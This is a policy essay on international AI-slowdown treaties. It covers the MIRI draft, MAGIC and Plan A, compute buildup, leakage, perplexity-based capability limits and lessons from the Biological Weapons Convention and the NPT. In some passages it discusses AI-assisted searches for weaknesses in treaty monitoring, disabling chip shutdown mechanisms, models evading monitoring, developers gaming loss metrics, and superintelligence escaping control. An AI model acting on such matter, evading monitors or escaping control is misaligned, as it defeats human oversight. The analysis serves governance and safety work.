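Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan, in the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the work and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic thinks the plan lacks a procedure because rules that Washington would accept tend to be ones that Beijing wouldn't. A vote between two countries can end in a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

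One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author added that even case-by-case bargaining, with research in the open and each side able to destroy the other's chips, would be much better than no deal. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that such a deal would last. The critic answered that the lack of rules would also discourage governments from signing, because a rival could use its power to destroy their chips in an unrelated dispute. China might even gain from the destruction of both countries' chips if its economy came to depend less on AI than America's.

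Kokotajlo also expects arguments over who should hold that power. Canada and Mongolia would gain some of it just by hosting data centres, and talks could fail if countries disagree about who else should have it. Kokotajlo wants any country that uses it to lose a great deal by doing so, so that none would use it over a tariff.

But the growing benefits that give members a reason to stay would also make them reluctant to punish a member that cheated, a point that Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, credits to Tom Davidson. If one country broke the deal, the other could punish it by destroying its chips, but would expect to lose its own chips in return. The more both economies depended on AI, the less believable the threat would be. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. A new US president might decide, after some real progress on alignment, that American companies could safely go ahead,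 and other governments might not be frightened enough to wreck their own economies to stop them.

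## How a joint project shortens the path to the forbidden capability

A country that left a joint project would lose its share of future benefits but keep much of what it had learned there. It could then build the forbidden AI sooner than if it had spent the same years under a ban. Even if no country left, the project itself could build something uncontrollable with every member's approval. The treaty would then have failed at its purpose while still in force.

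### What a departing member keeps

A country that wants to race needs experts in building advanced AI, their methods, the weights of the best models, and chips. The proposals would leave it with very different amounts of each.

| | MIRI draft | MAGIC | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers who have spent years on other work | Scientists who know their own part of the project | Whole companies working close to the ceiling |
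| Methods | Mostly what people knew before the ban | What its scientists learned inside | Everything published, including algorithms that nobody may use |
| Weights | Mostly models from before the ban | None, unless it copies them | Its own companies' latest models |
| Chips | Monitored chips, which it should help neutralise before leaving | Any project chips on its soil | An agreed reserve, plus whatever it can hold on to |

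Weights are the easiest of these to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Someone could carry a copy out of the building unnoticed, which would be impossible with the atomic plants that the 1946 plan would have spread around the world. The joint project modelled on Intelsat would give each founder only part of the encrypted weights. But the chips that run a model generally need all of its weights in usable form, so a country with those chips on its soil would be well placed to copy them.

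To win a race, a country would need more than a model's weights. It would also need chips to run many copies of the model and to train its successor. The MIRI draft doesn't entirely prevent a buildup of chips, because factories would keep making them during the ban. A country that broke out of the ban after ten years might have far more compute than when it joined, though its researchers would be out of practice.

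### Compute that builds up during a slowdown

Plan A deliberately adds a lot of compute. One of its contributors warns that if the deal then broke down, the extra chips could easily make the world less safe than if nobody had slowed down.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* tries to quantify this danger. It compares the chips to flammable buildings that a city puts up while holding back a fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, driven by AI systems that do AI research. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

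| Deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time taken, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100× | 25× | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | About 600× | About 14 hours |

The last figure is probably too short, since an experiment has to finish before a human or AI can learn from it. But even a few weeks would be much less than the several months of warning in Gan's model.

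Forbidden algorithms would build up too. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a joint body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. As chips and methods spread, more companies and countries could also set off a fast intelligence explosion, and any of them might do so out of fear that another was about to.

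How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been anyway. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, building 10,000 times as much compute could be a serious mistake.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

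To keep the extra chips from outlasting the deal, Plan A would put each country's new data centres near its rival, in Mongolia and Canada, and let the rival withhold the codes that keep the chips running. Once those chips were gone, each country would fall back on an agreed reserve of older compute, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal.

The contributor prefers sites close to the rival because distant ones seem more likely to cause a war. An owner might think it could defend distant sites, or the rival might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

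The remedy depends on three things happening quickly. Inspectors have to detect the breach, the other country has to be able to destroy the chips, and its leaders have to choose to do it.

Forethought doubts that all three would work. If detection took several days, the explosion might already be over, or the cheat might have copied its new weights and methods to somewhere safe. A cheat could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. It could slow the destruction by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism in its chips and flying in troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests blocking AIs everywhere from helping to find such weaknesses, and barring the owner's forces from the region around its data centres.

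The decision to destroy the chips looks like the step most likely to fail. Fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. The punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the cheat could soon rebuild.

The reserves make the choice harder for China in particular. Forethought gives these shares of the world's compute in 2040:

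| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute under the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Reserves after the destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If China caught the United States cheating, carrying out its threat instead of leaving the chips alone would take China from a little over half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The United States would go from less than twice China's compute to ten times as much if it responded to Chinese cheating, so its threat is more believable than China's. More equal reserves would fix this, but the Americans would lose the advantage they are supposed to get back.

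Gan's model gives a rough idea of how reliable the threat needs to be. In the model, a 32% chance of a timely response was enough to deter cheating. The same chance would be enough here if the destruction of its chips left the cheat no better off than a race would. If detection, destruction and the decision each had a 70% chance of going right, all three would succeed 34% of the time, which is just enough. At 60% each, they would succeed only 22% of the time.

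So the remedy could plausibly deter a government that was tempted but unsure. It is least dependable if leaders stop fearing a race, because the threat would then weaken just as cheating became more tempting. Letting AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies.

Other countries complicate the threat further. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than countries with their own interests, and that vulnerability doesn't necessarily bring stability. Carrying out the threat by force could mean sending Chinese troops into Mongolia or American troops into Canada. If Europe also caught up, some of its data centres would presumably have to be within China's reach. The United States would then depend on China to stop a European breakout, but China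 and Europe might instead break out together.

Forethought leans towards first freezing the number of chips and slowly allowing better software, rather than the reverse. If that went badly, countries could add chips later, whereas a country that had already built the chips would be very reluctant to destroy them. But software leaks more easily. More compute also lets developers use larger models that reason in readable English, instead of more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Forethought isn't sure which order is safer.

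### What would leak, and what secrecy would cost

A member could also stay in the deal and pass its methods to a covert project. One of Plan A's contributors estimates how much would leak under three levels of openness. Under full transparency, almost everyone could read companies' code and algorithms. Under the filtered version, selected researchers and auditors would work cut off from outside networks and send out edited reports. The most secretive version would let them send only an occasional one-bit signal, a yes or a no.

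| Openness | Algorithms and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress a covert project could use | Safety information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Maximum secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | None |

The contributor labels the first column as the share protected, but the totals only work if it is the share that leaks. They assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, whose benefits a thief gets by stealing the weights. Under full transparency, 67% of the algorithms and data half and 10% of the compute half would leak, or about 38% of all progress. If three-quarters of progress came from compute, as Plan A's emphasis on hardware might allow, the total would fall to about 24%. All these inputs are one person's guesses.

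In the earlier example, five years of legal progress with a 38% leak let the covert project reach superintelligence in about 12 years instead of 16. With a 24% leak it would take between 13 and 14 years, and with a 7% leak a little over 15. On those numbers, maximum secrecy prevents most of the speedup that legal development would give the covert project.

But secrecy makes it much harder for outsiders to judge whether the legal work is safe. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes the difficulty on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a recent report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI, METR had to show that each question it asked was clearly connected to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months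 only a very small group at METR could discuss everything. When the group could talk to other researchers, those researchers raised many new points.

The same researcher concedes that full transparency would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China, and expects the world to settle for more limited transparency. MAGIC's compartments and security rules would probably put it near the secretive end of the table. That would protect its methods from covert projects, but member governments would have to rely heavily on the judgement of the people inside.

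### If the project itself crosses the line

Those insiders would have permission to do what nobody else could. One critic thinks no laboratory should have such an exemption, whoever runs it. If a training limit is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, the same danger applies to MAGIC, since a superintelligence wouldn't be easier to control because several governments owned it. The critic adds that people can accept a rule with no exceptions, but won't accept being told that a more responsible group will handle the danger for them.

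The argument about safety is very strong if nobody knows how to align superintelligence, because care doesn't help a developer who can't tell whether a system is safe. It is weaker for less capable systems, where the danger depends partly on how carefully people work. A laboratory free from competition could test its systems for longer and avoid risky designs. Governments already accept exemptions of this kind, such as the one that lets two laboratories keep live smallpox virus. But vaccines could contain a smallpox outbreak, while people might get no second chance with a superintelligence.

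Supporters of an outlet reply that the project could stop well short of superintelligence and use its AI for alignment research. The same contributor who estimated the leaks thinks solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed. To fit 1,000 years of progress into Plan A's five-year pause, AI would have to make research 200 times as fast. The contributor also thinks research on today's models might not apply to very different ones, just as safety work done before the transformer might have been mostly useless afterwards. If a ban stopped AI at a low level of capability, researchers could therefore spend ten years studying the wrong systems.

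On this view, a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the danger more than a badly run ten-year one. The contributor guesses that the chance of a great future would be 95% with a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50% with a ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. Besides good execution, the 95% figure assumes that AI can do trustworthy alignment research before it is dangerous, which Soares disputes.

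*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes an essay in which Altman and Brockman of OpenAI argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A joint project would therefore need a capability ceiling high enough for its AI to be useful but low enough for people to stay in charge, and a way to measure how close the AI was to that ceiling.

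### The dispute over perplexity

Two leading AI companies showed how hard that is in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring AI progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure about the next token, or chunk of text, as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

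Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree on limits based partly on this measure, and would cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

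Companies could cross such a limit quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the older rate but about seven weeks at the newer one, leaving two governments little time to agree on whether to stop.

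Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The largest is that it misses reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures:

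| Model | Loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of these models by loss, but o3 is the most capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress between the two models.

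Kaplan also warns that developers could change their scores by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Scores can also differ without any manipulation. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first has a loss of 0.70 per token, while the second has a loss of about 0.54 and seems far more advanced. Companies could correct for this fairly easily, but they would first have to agree on a method.

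A cap on finished models would also let better methods accumulate while it is in force. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the problems with limiting pre-training. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post prefers to cap compute instead, partly because China might steal the accumulated methods and end the slowdown.

Governments that cap compute must decide which uses count toward the cap. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable while leaving them free to do safety research. They admit the boundary is too fuzzy to draw perfectly, and would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous work through.

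Anthropic plans to track several measures, including overall capability, how well models evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer than perplexity to what people fear, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

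A ban needs less precision than a joint project. The MIRI draft can set its limit well below the training runs that companies have already done safely, so a moderate measurement error would probably do no harm at first. A joint project has less room for error because its AI has to be capable enough to speed up alignment research, and nobody knows how far that is from being too capable to control.

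## The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments later accepted a ban much like the one Gromyko had proposed for atomic weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It outlaws germ weapons, has no end date and provides for no inspectors, which makes it the best historical test of an indefinite ban with weak monitoring.

### What members promised

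Under Article I, members must never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The treaty does not list forbidden germs, so a laboratory can grow anthrax to test a vaccine, though not to fill a bomb.

Because the ban depends on purpose, it doesn't go out of date. It covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, as Richard Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on talks about the treaty. After biologists learned to recombine DNA in the 1970s, members agreed in 1980 that the treaty already outlawed using the technique for weapons, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. An AI ban with a limit in FLOP, by contrast,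 is fairly easy for inspectors to check but weakens as algorithms improve.

A ban on purposes is much harder to check. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector would have to work out what its owner intended. The 1946 consultants wanted to spare inspectors of atomic plants that job. The British officials who wrote the first draft of the treaty thought ordinary verification was impossible in microbiology.

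Member countries of the convention that suspect a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate. But any permanent member of the council can veto an investigation, and the permanent members included the Soviet Union and now include Russia. No country made a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Only China voted with Russia to investigate.

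The treaty is of unlimited duration, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. In return for joining, members get the right under Article X to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology.

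### Why states gave the weapons up

President Richard Nixon had renounced germ weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty to sign. In the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon called their consequences "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable" and limited American research to defensive work such as immunisation. The United States then destroyed its stocks.

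American officials saw little military need for biological weapons. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons are also cheap, so developing them further might have shown poorer countries how to threaten a superpower. Nixon also had political reasons to give them up, as he was under pressure over the use of tear gas and Agent Orange in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

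The United States gave up biological weapons that worked but that it thought it could do without. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that by 1969 the American military had accepted seven germ agents for use and could produce 650 tons a month at plants such as Pine Bluff in Arkansas. Davis, a former British intelligence analyst, thinks Nixon's announcement left people with the false impression that the programme had failed.

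Nixon also promised that the renunciation would not leave the country open to surprise, because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes. According to Davis, Western governments instead cut budgets, closed intelligence desks, and transferred or retired the people who understood the subject. In 1979 a senior British official was still calling the threat from germ weapons "nebulous".

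### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the late 1920s. It signed the treaty in 1972, but its leaders did not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own weapons. Davis says they regarded the agreement as worthless. In 1973 and 1974, the Politburo set up an organisation now known as Biopreparat, which developed weapons under the cover of civilian biotechnology. Its tasks included improving the weapons through genetic engineering, and Soviet work on recombinant DNA weapons had begun before the treaty took effect.

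Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that the defence ministry's germ laboratories employed another 15,000. Biopreparat had 52 sites, though some were only workshops or garages. Civilian work was never much more than 15% of the activity at any site. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent, mainly plague, smallpox and anthrax. By 1985 the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles that could carry plague.

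Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years. That was a lot for a biology programme but modest next to the cost of nuclear weapons. A poor state could not have copied the whole programme, but it could have afforded a much smaller one.

The programme's leaders expected arms control to become more intrusive, so they worked on small, mobile factories that inspectors would struggle to find, and on making drugs and weapons with similar equipment. A covert AI project under a ban would probably also adapt to whatever methods inspectors were using. The Soviet programme's civilian cover was also partly real. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* credits the wider programme with medical discoveries and with vaccines that greatly reduced anthrax in people and cattle.

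| Date | What happened | Years after the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1974 | The Politburo creates Biopreparat | Before it took effect |
| April 1979 | Anthrax escapes from a military site in Sverdlovsk | 4 |
| March 1980 | The United States publicly asks for an explanation | 5 |
| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik defects to Britain | 15 |
| January 1991 | British and American experts visit Biopreparat sites | 16 |
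| 1992 | Boris Yeltsin admits the programme existed | 17 |

### What Sverdlovsk proved

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory but could not prove it. They raised the matter at the treaty's first review conference in 1980.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to renounce germ weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city. The KGB had seized the hospital records, so the team used a list of the dead and interviewed their families. It identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

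The researchers plotted where the victims had been in the daytime on 2 April and found that most had been in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Bad meat could not explain this pattern, or the tissue samples that Russian pathologists had secretly kept, which showed that the victims had breathed the germs in.

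In 1994, fifteen years after the leak, Meselson's team published proof that the anthrax had come through the air from the military site, but the findings did not show what the site was doing with it. The team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths, and a laboratory could legally hold that much to test vaccines. So even conclusive evidence of the accident would not by itself have shown that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because whether holding a pathogen is legal depends on its purpose. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, finding an undeclared training run above the limit would be enough to prove a violation.

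### How the secret came out

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989 during a trip to France. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow privately, and their experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

Soviet experts visited American sites that December. One of them was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who defected in 1992. For nearly twenty years, Soviet officials had justified their own weapons programme partly by pointing to an American one that no longer existed. A few days of visits convinced Alibekov that the Americans had abandoned their programme. This is a decent argument for inspections even where they might miss a well-hidden violation, because they can also show that a country is complying.

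Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992 and said the following month that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. (He had been the Communist Party's chief official there in 1979.) That September, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories. But the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Davis wrote in 1999 that Western experts had been unable to visit the defence ministry's sites. In recent years the US State Department has judged that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

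### Iraq

Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it was not yet a full party when it built its weapons. Its programme dated from at least 1974. It made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al-Hakam, a factory it completed quickly using equipment from civilian plants. According to Davis, by the end of 1990 Iraq had 25 missiles with germ warheads ready for use, and perhaps 160 bombs or more.

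After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq with far stronger powers than any arms control treaty had offered. They still needed until 1995 to make Iraq admit that it had had an offensive programme, and they then suspected that it was hiding more. In 1999 they had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned the programme, but searchers found no stocks of germ weapons after the American invasion of 2003. The inspectors had first failed for four years to find a real programme, and later could not rule out one that had mostly gone. The second failure matters for AI because a government that wrongly suspects a covert project might restart its own.

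### Thirty-five years of talks about verification

In 1991, the treaty's members set up a group of experts to study whether anyone could verify compliance. The group examined 21 methods, including inspections, satellite surveillance and declarations of facilities. It reported in 1993 that no single method would be enough, but that some combinations could help distinguish permitted from forbidden work.

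Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories, accept occasional visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. A new international organisation would have run the system.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and biological defence laboratories. Both complaints had some merit, because a short visit could easily miss a military programme hidden inside a legal industry, and that industry had valuable secrets to lose. AI companies would probably make similar complaints about any deal that left them in business.

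The review conference at the end of that year might still have agreed on a final declaration. On the morning of its last day, 7 December, the chair of its drafting committee circulated a draft with some passages still in dispute (Disarmament Diplomacy, *The Draft Final Declaration*, 2001). The United States then proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. Members did not formally take up verification again for two decades.

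In the meantime, they relied on annual reports about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence programmes. Members had introduced these reports in 1987, and the Soviet Union took part while it was running Biopreparat. No more than 113 countries, about three-fifths of the members, have filed in any one year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Nobody is responsible for checking whether the reports are true.

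The support unit, which members created in 2006, organises meetings and collects the reports. In 2022 members agreed to enlarge it from three staff to four. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has about 500. The treaty's budget is just over $2.1 million a year, according to a UN booklet on the convention.

### The working group since 2022

Members set up a new working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. It could meet for 15 days a year for four years, and its result needed every member's agreement. Members hoped to finish by the end of 2025. They began discussing a full draft that August, but progress towards adopting it stalled in December.

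The treaty's annual meeting that month went even worse. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the 119 delegations could not agree on a programme of work or on the rules of procedure. They adopted their report and closed the meeting on the first of its three days.

Members of the working group had provisionally agreed on about 75% of the text by the end of the February 2026 session and 93.5% by the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These figures overstate how close members were to agreement, because no passage is final until they accept the whole document. The remaining disagreements were also among the hardest. Countries that buy biological equipment wanted to challenge export refusals, and sellers wanted to keep control of what they sold. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's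 *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this issue as deeply contested.

Members also disagreed about verification. In February the United States wanted to limit it to the promises not to have weapons and to destroy existing ones, while others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, including peaceful exchange. Members were split on whether every measure had to be legally binding. Guthrie thought a few delegations were holding up the process, and named Russia and Iran as the two that had objected in recent sessions.

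The group's last five days of negotiation began on 7 December 2026. UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates that the treaty had helped prevent catastrophe for over 50 years but had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if delegates agree on the text, it will not create an inspection system. It would have the 2027 review conference set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification. The chair has warned that decisions the 2027 conference cannot put into effect immediately may have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

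An AI ban would have to adapt faster than this. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit set in FLOP would be more than 200 times too loose after five years. Two governments could agree on a new limit faster than 189 governments could, which is a good reason for the small Executive Council in the MIRI draft, but either of the two could still block the change.

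### Whether the ban has lasted

As a legal commitment, the treaty has lasted well. It has been in force for more than 51 years, and no member has left. It has 189 members according to the UN, or 190 according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Two more countries joined in 2025.

The Soviet Union violated the treaty for at least its first 17 years, about a third of the time it has been in force. While bound by the treaty, it built a greater capacity for biological weapons than any country had before. South Africa, another member, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s.

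People who admire the treaty usually point to the limited spread and use of germ weapons. Guthrie argues that these weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. No government now openly claims to have them or defends having them. The Soviet Union never used its arsenal in a war, and Iraq did not fire its germ warheads in 1991.

It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Some governments may have decided against a programme because of it, and nobody would hear about those decisions. But most governments had little use for germ weapons anyway, and the threat of nuclear retaliation gave the Soviet Union a strong reason not to use them, with or without the treaty. The treaty plausibly helped keep uninterested governments from changing their minds, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which badly wanted the weapons.

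Weak monitoring may even have helped the treaty stay in force. A government that wanted germ weapons could stay in the treaty and cheat with little risk, so it had no reason to alarm everyone by leaving. Without proof of cheating, other members had no clear occasion to respond. Better monitoring would probably have improved compliance, but it might also have forced a crisis that ended the treaty. So the fact that no country has left is very weak evidence about how long an AI ban would keep superintelligence from being built.

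### How far the comparison with AI holds

The treaty was much easier to keep than an AI ban would be, because members gave up almost nothing that a voter or company would miss. Germ weapons have no commercial value, and members kept the entire biotechnology industry, with its vaccines, drugs and crops. The treaty's long life is therefore no evidence that a ban could survive growing pressure from the benefits given up. Members also did not stay because of shared benefits, which supporters of a joint project hope would keep countries in. The exchanges for peaceful uses of biology promised in Article X still have no dedicated mechanism, and countries stayed anyway.

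The convention allowed defensive research, which also relieved some of the pressure to cheat, since a government that feared an attack could work on vaccines and detectors, but it made violations harder to recognise. In September 2001, journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. The government said both projects were defensive, and they probably were, but an inspector who found them in another country might well have called them violations. Weeks later, somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

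A joint AI project, or the companies working under Plan A, would create the same kind of confusion on a larger scale. Alignment researchers need to study dangerous behaviour in capable models, so they would have a good excuse for building such models. The MIRI draft would allow less research, so there would be fewer excuses of this kind.

The most important difference from an AI ban is that the world could survive a violation of the convention. The Soviet Union spent years preparing to spread plague and smallpox, and its enemies remained able to deter it. Nixon had given up American weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise, so Soviet cheating gave Washington little reason to reverse that decision. If superintelligence gave its builder a decisive advantage or escaped control, a single successful covert project would make the ban permanently useless. Governments that believed this would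 find it much harder to keep complying if they suspected others of cheating.

Gan's model of an AI pause gives a rough idea of how much better monitoring would have to be. The table compares the detection rate needed at the start of the model's main example with the much lower rates in the Soviet case, estimated by treating the time from the start of 1974 until discovery as typical.

| What counts as discovery | Time taken | Detection rate per month | Chance of discovery within 12 months |
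|---|---|---|---|
| The American accusation of March 1980 | About 6 years | 0.014 | 15% |
| Pasechnik's defection in October 1989 | Almost 16 years | 0.005 | 6% |
| What Gan's example requires | – | 0.032 | 32% |

These estimates come from a single programme in a closed country, so they could be far off. Large data centres are much easier to find than fermenters, because they use a lot of power and depend on chips that very few companies can make. But that advantage shrinks as the compute needed falls, and a ban would then depend more on whistleblowers and spies. The Soviet programme grew to some 65,000 people and went about 15 years before a senior insider reached the West, and a covert AI project might employ only a few hundred people.

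In 1980, American officials had good reason to suspect a Soviet violation but no proof, and a respected scientist found the Soviet explanation believable. They waited 12 years for an admission, and the delay did them little harm. With similar evidence about an AI project, a government might have less than a year to decide whether to trust its rival or start building.

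## Nuclear nonproliferation

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons but promises them access to nuclear energy, so it is the best historical test of a ban paired with a permitted alternative. It also resembles the arrangement that the American consultants rejected in 1946, in which countries would run their own atomic plants and inspectors would check them. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal, and the only one that joined without nuclear weapons and later built them.

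### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, sets out the bargain in four articles. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they let the IAEA check all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and entitles them to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

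The treaty lets five countries keep their weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

Article IV doesn't rule out any particular technology. Although the 1946 plan would have reserved uranium enrichment and plutonium separation for an international authority, a member may do either as long as inspectors can account for the material. So a country can come close to building a bomb without breaking any rule. Specialists call this position nuclear latency.

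Latency is easier to reach than it sounds because enriching uranium for reactor fuel is most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, and only another 167 to reach 90%.

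Engineers measure this effort in separative work. The table shows how much of the work of enriching uranium to 90% uranium-235 is already done when a plant reaches each lower level, assuming its waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Enrichment level | Example | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Iran's limit under a 2015 deal | 64% |
| 4.5% | Fuel for Iran's power reactor | 69% |
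| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors | 90% |
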